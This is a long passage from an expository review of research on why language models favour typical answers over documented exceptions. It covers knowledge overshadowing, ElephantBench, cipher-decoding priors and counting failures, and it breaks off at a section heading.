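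### How a model can know both lengths and choose wrongly

When a user asks how long the Pechora is, the model only has to recall one number. When a user asks whether the Rhine or the Pechora is longer, the model can name a river without first writing out either length. To answer from its knowledge, it would have to recall both lengths and compare them while computing a single token. The Rhine's fame can raise the probability of "Rhine" directly. This explanation is plausible, but the mechanism has not been observed, because Lehmann and colleagues analysed only the models' outputs.

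The outputs fit this explanation. The researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the popularity and word-association features, and it could also learn which position in the question a model favoured. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. For the larger models, their own numbers were the better predictor.

Larger models also used their numbers more selectively. They tended to follow them when the two values were far apart, so that even rough knowledge was enough, and to fall back on shortcuts when their numbers were unreliable. The odds calculation for Ceccaldi supports the same policy. In the smallest models, the size of the gap made almost no difference. A larger model may therefore make better use of an exceptional fact without having stored it more accurately.

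Lehmann and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on the three Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the models' choices agreed more often with the lengths they gave when asked directly, by nearly the same margin. If the models had written down both lengths and compared them, agreement should have been close to 100%. In many of the transcripts the researchers read, the model chose a river before giving any lengths, then gave lengths that supported its choice. In others, the lengths differed from the model's direct answers, or the model skipped the reasoning.

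All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact ratios may not apply to current chatbots.

### When the record contains two answers

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured something closer to the counts for the answer and its rival. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, from August 2026, has 1,094 closed-book questions, each with two documented answers. The questions come from 402 disagreements between web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they found independent support for both answers. In the prompt, they told the model to give every value it recalls if reputable sources disagree, so a model that gives only one answer has not simply misunderstood the task.

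Kimi-K3 did best of the 32 models tested, giving both answers on 52.4% of the questions. It gave only one answer on 45.3%, and on the remaining 2.4% it gave neither or added a wrong answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both answers about half the time. On 206 questions, no model gave both answers.

Larger models recalled more, but they improved faster at giving one answer than at giving both. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, the share of questions with neither answer fell from 81% to 9%, the share with only one rose from 17% to 59%, and the share with both rose from 2% to 32%.

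Pan and colleagues then counted the documents that supported each answer in a public collection of web text. They estimated how the results changed with each count while holding the other fixed. The table shows the change in percentage points when the logarithm of a count rises by one standard deviation.

| More documents for | Both answers | Only one answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
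| The less common answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more documents supported the common answer, models failed less often but were no more likely to give both answers. Whether they gave both depended much more on how many documents supported the less common answer. This suggests that, for exceptions, extra text about a subject helps mainly when it contains the exceptional fact. The small drop of 4 points is also consistent with knowledge overshadowing, in which a more frequent fact suppresses a less frequent one. However, these are correlations from one collection of text, and most developers do not disclose what their models were trained on.

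Thinking raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 points for GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 0.7 to 4.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. The two smallest models did slightly worse with thinking. When asked what year Frederick Douglass was born, one of them mentioned both 1817 and 1818 without thinking, but with thinking it gave only 1818 and described the records as consistent.

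### A rare account can be a mistake

Leaving out the less common answer is not always a fault. One ElephantBench question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth and accepts 26 and 27 August 1910. She was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th, so a web page that gives the 27th as her date of birth is making an error rather than documenting an exception. Eighteen of the 32 models gave both dates and usually explained the difference.

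Another question is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a same-sex marriage bill at its first reading. An early report gave 78, and the corrected figure is 80. None of the models gave both numbers, but "80" alone is the right answer.

Such cases are probably common in the benchmark. Pan and colleagues had a model sort the disagreements by cause, and it put 258 of the questions under direct disagreements between reports, where one report is often wrong. On average, the tested models gave both answers to 18% of these questions, compared with 39% of those where the sources had measured or estimated something differently. Some of the omissions may therefore reflect good judgement. ElephantBench measures how completely a model reproduces what sources report, so its scores are not error rates on exceptions.

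### When the favourite answer is not the most frequent word

If frequency alone determined a model's default answer, a model free to choose among many correct answers should favour the most common word. Parikh (2026) tested this in *The One-Word Census* with prompts such as "Name a tree". The third version, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with up to eight answers from each model to each prompt. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables.

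Parikh ranked the answers in each category by how often the words occur in general text. The models' top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for just 4 of 828 answers. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave. Drawing from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would have produced the models' top answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

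Within a category, more common words still tended to be given as answers more often (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but frequency could not explain which answer came first or by how much.

This rules out overall word frequency as the explanation, but not other explanations based on frequency. Parikh measured how often "carrot" and "potato" occur overall, not how often writers use them as examples of vegetables. The second measure is closer to the rival count, and "carrot" may well score higher on it. The census also contains no wrong answers, so it shows how strong a model's defaults are when nothing conflicts with them, but not whether they would override a stored fact.

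Models favor their default answers more strongly than people do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with surveys that recorded the first example people thought of. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's. When asked for a tree, 31% of people named oak first, while oak made up 95% of the models' answers.

Part of this concentration comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers after it has learned from general text. Parikh traced the effect in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% before fine-tuning to 54% afterwards. Some of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Even before fine-tuning, it ranked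 the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of the categories, so fine-tuning mainly strengthened an existing tendency.

Thinking also made answers more typical in 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off. On ElephantBench, thinking often helped models recall the less common answer, but that prompt asked for every account, whereas a prompt that asks only for a tree can be fully answered with "oak".

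Models evidently have default answers even when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked the 44 models in an earlier version of the census for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

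## Why does training on true statements still favour the typical answer?

Models miss exceptions even after training only on true statements, so false statements in the training data could explain only some of these errors. Researchers have proposed four other explanations. Frequent statements may suppress rarer ones with similar wording. A model may give the same guess whenever a question is unfamiliar. Exceptions may take more storage than rules do. Similar facts may interfere with one another in the weights. More than one of these could contribute to the same error, but they predict that models will miss different exceptions.

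### Frequent statements that suppress rarer ones

When a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea, a model may name Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. So much training text connects fame and North Korea with Kim that the word "singer" has too little influence on the answer. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formula for how often it happens.

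The formula compares two groups of true statements that share most of their wording but have different answers. It uses these quantities:

- The popularity ratio, P, is the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller one.
- The length ratio, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rarer case.
- The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the popular answer when that answer is right.
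- The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives the popular answer when the prompt calls for the rarer one.
- The relative hallucination rate is R = HR / RR.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared. Counting each word as one token, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. If a model answers "Kim Jong Un" 90% of the time when asked for a politician and 45% of the time when asked for a singer, then R = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. R would be 0 if the model never gave that answer when asked for a singer, and 1 if it gave it equally often for both.

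The proposed law is

R = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 has the same effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Laws of the same form, with their own constants, relate R to L and to the size of the model.

### How far the law has been tested

Ordinary text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count, so for the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them set every count exactly. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, one at a time. They kept P and L at 5:1 when not varying them. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each quantity.

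They then used these lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on English sentences about invented facts, such as the places and dates of fictitious events. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so for a true rate of 50% they would typically be off by about 4 points. This is good evidence that the pattern carries over from random tokens to sentences, although the researchers built both datasets to the same plan.

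The law can hold only over a limited range, because R cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, R for Llama-2-7B rose from 78.5% at a ratio of 10:1 to 100% at 100:1, and many exceptions in real text probably involve ratios well above that. With sentences about the dates of events, R for the same model rose from 45.7% to 70.5%, so the law's constants also depend on the material.

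There is less evidence from real training text. Zhang and colleagues put five prompts to OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. When asked for female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training text had 431 mentions of the more common combination of gender and job and none of the rarer one, so the model probably had no record of the rarer one to overshadow. For male nurses, the counts were 112,177 and 5,124, or about 22:1, and the model's list included a footballer and a woman. Five chosen prompts can illustrate the effect without showing how common it is.

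A test of prompt length on GPT-4o is also suggestive. The model answered 0% when asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive. It answered 50% when the prompt described the box at greater length but still called the cat dead. The added text increased L, but it also made the prompt more like the original thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

P is the number of statements with shared wording, and the fame of the wrong answer is a poor proxy for it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models often choose a well-known wrong option in multiple-choice tests.

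The study covers 22 models. One of them, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. But when Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two scientists, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

Ceccaldi's case shows a gap in the definition. In "The native language of Daniel Ceccaldi is", every word except his name would be the same for anyone else. Taken literally, the law predicts that the model will answer with the most common native language overall, which may not be Italian. The model answers "Italian" because the name itself resembles Italian names, and counting shared words doesn't capture that resemblance.

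### A constant guess for unfamiliar inputs

A network that had to answer without access to the question would do best to give each answer the probability it has in the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call the best prediction that ignores the input the optimal constant solution. They trained networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them images. The predictions generally came closer to this constant as the test inputs differed more from the training data. This did not hold in some cases, including images altered to fool the network.

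The proposed mechanism is that the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Training fits the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal to zero in a late layer, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

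Language models show a related tendency, but the answer they fall back on depends on fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They made B the right answer to half of the questions that were unfamiliar to the model and C the right answer to the other half. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C.

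The researchers could also change which answer the model fell back on. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not have this effect.

A constant guess does not depend on the question, so it would be the same for Ceccaldi and for a man called Tanaka. It could explain why GPT-2 XL gave "Canadian" for the invented Balo Windhair, since the model gave that answer whoever the subject was, but not why the same model gave "Japanese" for Hirashima Hideyoshi. A fallback guess could produce both answers only if the model had a separate one for each kind of name, which neither of these studies tested.

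Fading signals are also a poor explanation for errors about well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that follow learned associations from other errors. LLaMA-3-8B made the association errors mainly about popular subjects and hardly ever about the least popular ones. The model's internal signal for the subject was about as strong in these errors as in correct answers.

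### Why exceptions take more room than rules

Suppose a model has to record the nationalities of 1,000 people with Italian-sounding names, of whom 950 are Italian and 50 are French. In the most compact code, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so recording an Italian takes 0.07 bits and recording a French person takes 4.3. The 50 exceptions take 216 bits, while the other 950 people take only 70. A model with limited space could store just the rule "they are Italian" and save all 286 bits, but it would get the 50 French people wrong.

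Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows why an accurate model has to memorise rare cases anyway. The paper defines how far a model has memorised an example as

probability of the right answer after training with the example − probability after training without it.

A model might call Ceccaldi French 90% of the time if its training data include his nationality and 5% of the time if they do not. Its memorisation score for that fact would be the difference, 0.85. For Jean Marais, whose first name suggests the right answer, the two figures might be 95% and 90%, a score of only 0.05.

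A learner that sees an unusual example once cannot tell whether it is a one-off or belongs to a small group that will turn up again. Many kinds of data contain a large number of these small groups, so ignoring all of them substantially raises the error rate. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

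Anything that limits memorisation therefore tends to hurt rare groups most. Regularisation, for example, discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. In the overshadowing experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps weights small, made models give the popular answer to the rarer question more often.

### How often a model has seen the fact

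Facts that follow no rule also set a lower limit on how often some models invent things. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, from systematic ones, such as the result of a sum. Their result concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often statements actually occur. When such a model generates arbitrary statements, the share it invents must be at least close to

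number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data / number of training examples.

If 200 of 1,000 training examples contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model's minimum rate of false statements is near 20%. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next true statement will be new. The model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen, and nearly all plausible unseen statements are false.

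The result does not imply that a model must be wrong about facts that appear only once in its training data. It also gives no minimum error rate for facts that appear several times, so it does not show that missing a widely documented exception is unavoidable. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that when the bound was fitted as an exact formula, the coefficients varied greatly between models and datasets. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound gives no information once the training corpus is large enough.

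### When rules and facts compete for space

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, treat the competition for storage directly. They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

retained information = rules + facts that the rules do not determine + a record of which examples happened to be in the training data.

If a model can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever it uses for rules is unavailable for facts. Suppose the model must accept every true fact, and false candidates vastly outnumber true ones. If b units of information are left for each fact, the model must also accept at least a fraction e⁻ᵇ of the false candidates. With 3 units per fact, that minimum is 5%. If the rules use one unit per fact, leaving 2, it rises to 13.5%.

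Xu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial facts made of three symbols: an entity, a relation and a second entity. Rules made some of these facts follow from others, much as a father's mother is always a grandmother. They kept the number of training facts fixed and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. With more rules, networks of a given size accepted more false versions of the basic facts, though larger networks accepted fewer. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information went to each part, and their bounds do not determine how training divides the space.

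The rules in these experiments never contradicted the facts, so the results explain why a model might lose an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a bassist, but do not show that it will replace an exception with the default answer. Showing that would also require explaining how the rule affects the answer once the fact is weak or missing.

### How similar facts interfere

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and storing a fact links the key to an answer. When someone asks about a subject, each stored fact adds to the score of its own answer in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the subject's key. For keys scaled to length 1, the overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they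 are unrelated.

Take ten people with Italian-sounding names, of whom nine are Italian and one, Ceccaldi, is French. Let r be the overlap between his key and each of the others. When someone asks about Ceccaldi, the scores are

- French: 1, from his own record
- Italian: r + r + ... + r = 9r, from the nine other records.

"Italian" wins if r is greater than 1/9, or about 0.11, because the contributions of the nine Italians add up even though each resembles Ceccaldi only slightly. With 19 Italians, the threshold falls to 1/19. With nine Italians and three copies of Ceccaldi's record in the memory, the threshold rises to 3/9.

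The contributions add up only because the neighbours share an answer. If the nine other people spoke nine different languages, each of those languages would score r, and "French" would have the highest score at any overlap below 1. An exception is therefore subject to more than the background noise that Smith and colleagues describe.

### When training corrects the interference

The simple memory stores every fact with the same strength. Gradient training, the method developers use for language models, adjusts the weights more when the model's answer is worse, so it can correct the error. If all ten keys overlap by 0.2, "Italian" scores 1.8 for Ceccaldi and "French" scores 1. A correction that adds 0.5 to "French" and subtracts 0.5 from "Italian" puts "French" ahead, 1.5 to 1.3.

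The same correction affects the Italians only a fifth as much, because their keys overlap with his by 0.2. For each of them, "Italian" falls from 2.6 to 2.5 and "French" rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The memory now gives the right answer for all ten people. In this toy case, some correction will work as long as the overlap is below 1.

Training may still fail to make that correction, for several reasons:

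- The exception appears too rarely, or training ends too early, for the small adjustments to add up.
- The keys are nearly identical. The correction must exceed 0.4 at an overlap of 0.2, but 3.55 at an overlap of 0.9.
- The network holds so many facts that it cannot adjust one without disturbing others.
- Regularisation holds back the large weights that the correction needs.
- Later training on similar subjects undoes it.

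Kaplan and colleagues tested the last of these. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the countries of invented places and checked whether it still knew the countries of real ones. Some invented places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. After the model learned a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on the real places was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random codes, the drop never exceeded 4 points, even though the model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases.

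With 10,000 new facts, the researchers also mixed realistic names with varying amounts of random code, and the results fell between the two extremes. The table shows how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities before fine-tuning, and how much accuracy the model then lost.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
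|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference between similar subjects, since a general shortage of space would have caused similar losses whatever the places were called. It is only indirect evidence about exceptions, because the experiment measured how a model forgets facts it already knew, and the invented places were spread over real countries instead of sharing one default answer. The theory also predicts the order of the losses but not their size.

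### Adding up the subject and the question

Studies of circuits inside models give some direct support to the idea that separate contributions add up. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each network component raised or lowered the score of each possible next word.

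When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components, called subject heads, respond to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Subject heads do this whatever the question is, so the name Michael Jordan triggers "basketball" even when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads respond to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, with nearly the same preferences whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers also promote many countries without favouring the right one. The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the question promote it.

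Adding scores in this way is compatible with Bayes' rule. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so adding scores multiplies odds. The sum goes wrong only if the contributions are too large or too small for the evidence behind them.

The study covers only facts that the model recalled, in a small set of handwritten prompts, so it does not show which answer the sum would favour for an exception. Unlike the Colosseum's name, Ceccaldi's supports both answers, because the surname suggests "Italian" and the memory of the man suggests "French". The relation heads would promote both languages, along with many others. Chughtai and colleagues have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

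### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about missed exceptions.

| Explanation | When a model should miss an exception | Which wrong answer it should give |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge overshadowing | Statements with similar wording but another answer greatly outnumber it | The answer in those statements |
| Constant guess | The subject is unfamiliar | The same answer for every unfamiliar subject |
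| Limited storage | The exception is rare and the model is small or heavily regularised | Any plausible answer, including the default |
| Interference | Its key resembles the keys of many ordinary cases | The answer those cases share |

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B made with near certainty. It measured how close the models came to giving the right answer by ranking that answer among all the tokens they could have produced. For common facts, the right answer's median rank was 5 to 6. For long-tail facts, the median was between 16 and 42, and more than a third of the right answers ranked outside the top 100.

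A right answer in fifth place is consistent with competition between stored facts, while one outside the top 100 suggests that the model stored little. However, there are few common languages, and a question about someone's native language makes all of them more likely answers, so "French" could rank highly for Ceccaldi even if the model had stored nothing about him.

Competition is the more plausible explanation for well-known exceptions, because the subject is familiar and the training data repeat the fact. For obscure exceptions, weak storage probably matters more, and the model gives the default answer when it fails to retrieve the exception.

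### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger models overshadow rare facts more, and suggest that they compress information more strongly. If this trend held for today's chatbots, they would miss more exceptions as they grew. But the evidence covers models only up to 13 billion parameters and is less clear than the law suggests.

The 2024 results with random tokens include five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with the same basic design. Across four popularity ratios, R averaged 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At the 100:1 ratio, however, R was higher for the smallest model (95.8%) than for the largest (92.7%). Llama 2 and Mistral had higher averages, around 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

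The training procedure may also have favoured the conclusion. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, the Pythia models and Phi-2 had their weights updated after every 16 examples, while GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had theirs updated after every example. All the models went through the data 40 times, so these larger models received 16 times as many updates. The results do not separate the effect of the extra updates from the effect of model size.

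Later studies find that larger models recall rare facts better, as the formula from Smith and colleagues describes. The two findings can both be true, because R and recall measure different things. R counts how often a model gives the popular answer to the rarer question. It does not distinguish between the right answer and some third answer. The following invented figures show how R and recall can rise together:

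| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular answer when it is right (RR) | 60% | 90% |
| Popular answer to the rarer question (HR) | 30% | 54% |
| Right answer to the rarer question | 10% | 40% |
| Another wrong answer to the rarer question | 60% | 6% |
| R = HR / RR | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The larger model overshadows more by this measure, but it gets the exception right four times as often. Most of the change comes from a drop in other wrong answers. Similarly, on ElephantBench, larger Qwen3.5 models more often gave only one of two documented answers, but they also more often gave both.

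Increasing model size may still help less with exceptions than with other facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. The rate of errors about the subject's identity was 55% for the smaller models and 12% for the larger ones, while errors about specific details were only about 25% lower in the larger models. Exceptions are often such details. For example, a model may correctly identify Ceccaldi as an actor long before it reliably recalls his native language.

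The two measures also come from models trained in different ways. In the overshadowing experiments, models of every size were trained on the same small datasets, whereas larger commercial models are usually trained on more text than smaller ones. A fair test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same number of weight adjustments, and report how often each gives the right answer, the default answer or something else.

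## Does the likelier answer win even when the right one can be worked out?

Weak storage and competition between facts are hard to tell apart in Ceccaldi's case, because nobody can see how well a model remembers him. Researchers can avoid this problem by using tasks whose answers follow from the prompt.

One such task is a shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". To decode "dbu", a model needs only the alphabet and the size of the shift, which the prompt states. The steps are the same whether the result is a common word or gibberish. If a model decodes common words more accurately, the likely explanation is its prior, since it isn't missing any fact about the uncommon ones.

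Most messages that people encode are ordinary text, so ordinary text is the default answer here and an odd string of words is the exception. A correctly decoded message rules out every other answer, which a faint memory of Ceccaldi does not. The decoded message's likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, and the prior should not matter.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that an answer's likelihood would affect a language model's accuracy even when the model could work out the right answer, because developers train these models mainly to predict the next word. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It counted 30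 letters correctly, but when given 29 it also answered 30, which is much more common in ordinary text.

How common the task is also matters. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle solutions, which makes it over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It had evidently produced a fluent sentence instead of carrying out the procedure.

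Models may do better on likely text partly because they have memorised the encoded forms of common words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports signs of this in GPT-4o, whose accuracy held steady from the first letter to the third only for English words with a shift of 3, the shift associated with Julius Caesar.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, did better than GPT-4 but showed the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version on the cipher. It got 8% of the most likely sentences wrong and 53% of the least likely, compared with 49% and 87% for GPT-4. It also tended to generate more thinking text for unlikely answers, which suggests that they were harder for it.

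### Correct steps, wrong word

Reasoning step by step does not remove a model's bias toward likelier answers, because the model still has to turn its steps into an answer. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model may write "STAY". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) measured how often this happens in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then give the whole word. The likely strings were words such as "mariner", and the unlikely ones were nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The table gives the results per 100 strings.

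| Shift | Strings | All steps right | Final answer right | Right steps, wrong answer | Wrong steps, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 13 | Likely | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4's steps were fully correct as often for unlikely strings as for likely ones, but its final answers were right 70% of the time for likely strings and 26% for unlikely ones. With a shift of 4, when its steps decoded an unlikely string correctly, it still gave a different final answer two thirds of the time. A shift of 4 is rare online, so memorised pairs of coded and plain words are a poor explanation for the gap.

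The last column shows that the prior also corrects mistakes. At a shift of 4, if GPT-4 had copied out its own letters, it would have scored 26% on likely strings and 21% on unlikely ones, an average of 23.5%. It instead scored 53% and 8%, an average of 30.5%. Favouring real words raised its average accuracy but more than halved its accuracy on unlikely strings.

Favoring the likelier answer can be sensible for a model that makes mistakes. Suppose "STAY" is 1,000 times as likely as "STAZ" beforehand, and the model writes Z instead of Y once in 200 attempts. When its steps spell "STAZ", the odds are still 5 to 1 that the message was "STAY". The better remedy is then to make the steps more reliable. GPT-4 seems to have been capable of carrying them out reliably, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters.

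### Measuring the prior inside Llama 3

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked inside a model for the same bias toward likelier answers. (They are a different team from the one that named knowledge overshadowing.) They gave Llama 3 8B the coded word "jogjefm", in which each letter is shifted one place forward in the alphabet. The model correctly listed the decoded letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, which spell "infidel", but then answered "infield".

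The model had already written all the letters it needed, so it only had to copy them. The correct answer, "infidel", starts with the token "inf", but the model wrote the more likely token "in" and continued with "field".

To measure the prior, the researchers asked the model to guess the answer before it saw any coded text, using a prompt as close as possible to the real one. They avoided hinting that the answer was an English word. They recorded how strongly the model favoured the first token of each word in a large set of seven-letter English words.

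Next, they compared this ranking with the model's intermediate results on real questions. Llama 3 8B processes text through 32 layers in sequence. A technique called the logit lens treats an intermediate layer's output as if it came from the last layer, which gives a provisional ranking of possible answers. For every question and layer, the researchers tested whether this provisional ranking correlated with the ranking from the blind guess. Most layers correlated with the prior on practically all questions or on none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prior affects only certain layers, so it might be possible to separate it from the computation of the right answer. However, their test counted any statistically significant correlation, even a weak one, and a correlation does not show that a layer causes the errors.

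A blind guess also measures the prior imperfectly, because a model's preferences depend on the question. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that fine-tuned chat models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, whereas the same kind of model tends to give them when it miscounts.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, keep the real question but remove the evidence by asking models which cipher shift had produced a set of random letters. No shift was more plausible than another, but three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models each clearly favoured some shifts. One strongly preferred a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher.

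### Two ways to weaken it

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the influence of the prior on three tasks: decoding the cipher, counting identical letters, and forming acronyms from the first letters of a list of words. They added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples of a task, adjusting either the whole network or a single layer.

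They also made sure that no answer token in the test had appeared as an answer in the fine-tuning data. If the fine-tuned model correctly counted 43 letters, for example, 43 had not been an answer in that data. This precaution mattered for a probe they had also trained, a small network that reads answers from the model's internal activity. The probe did well when they split the examples at random, but its accuracy fell to zero on answers that were missing from its training data.

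| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction contains no information about how to count, so the rise from 11.5% to 49.2% is good evidence that the model could already count better than its answers suggested. The instruction barely helped with the cipher, though.

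Fine-tuning worked better but is harder to interpret, because training on thousands of examples can teach the model a procedure as well as weaken its prior. To check for this, the researchers used two tasks in which every answer is rare, so the prior should favour none of them. The tasks were multiplying two three-digit numbers and writing out a letter a given number of times. Fine-tuning improved performance on these tasks too, but by clearly less. That supports their explanation, although multiplication may also be harder to teach.

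The pattern of counting errors is more persuasive. Before fine-tuning, the model did well on common numbers, such as multiples of ten, and scored 0% on most others. After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer peaked at common numbers and depended on the length of the list instead.

### A right count that does not reach the answer

A more recent experiment also suggests that a model can represent the correct count internally but still output a wrong one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. In the three models that failed, a simple probe could read the correct count from the internal activity at the same layers where the wrong answer took over. A block late in the network then replaced the correct count with a fixed answer, such as 8 in the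 smallest Llama model and 14 in the next larger one.

These wrong answers are not round numbers, and they depended on the format. Two of the three models counted correctly when the words had commas between them instead of spaces. The smallest Llama model also counted repeated 1s and 0s correctly. So the default was tied to lists of repeated words, and how common a number is in general cannot explain it.

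Switching off the responsible block in the smallest model did not produce the right answer. For lists of 12 or 15 words, the output changed from 8 to 16. The correct count may have been present in a form that a probe could read but the rest of the network could not use.

### Do current models still do this?

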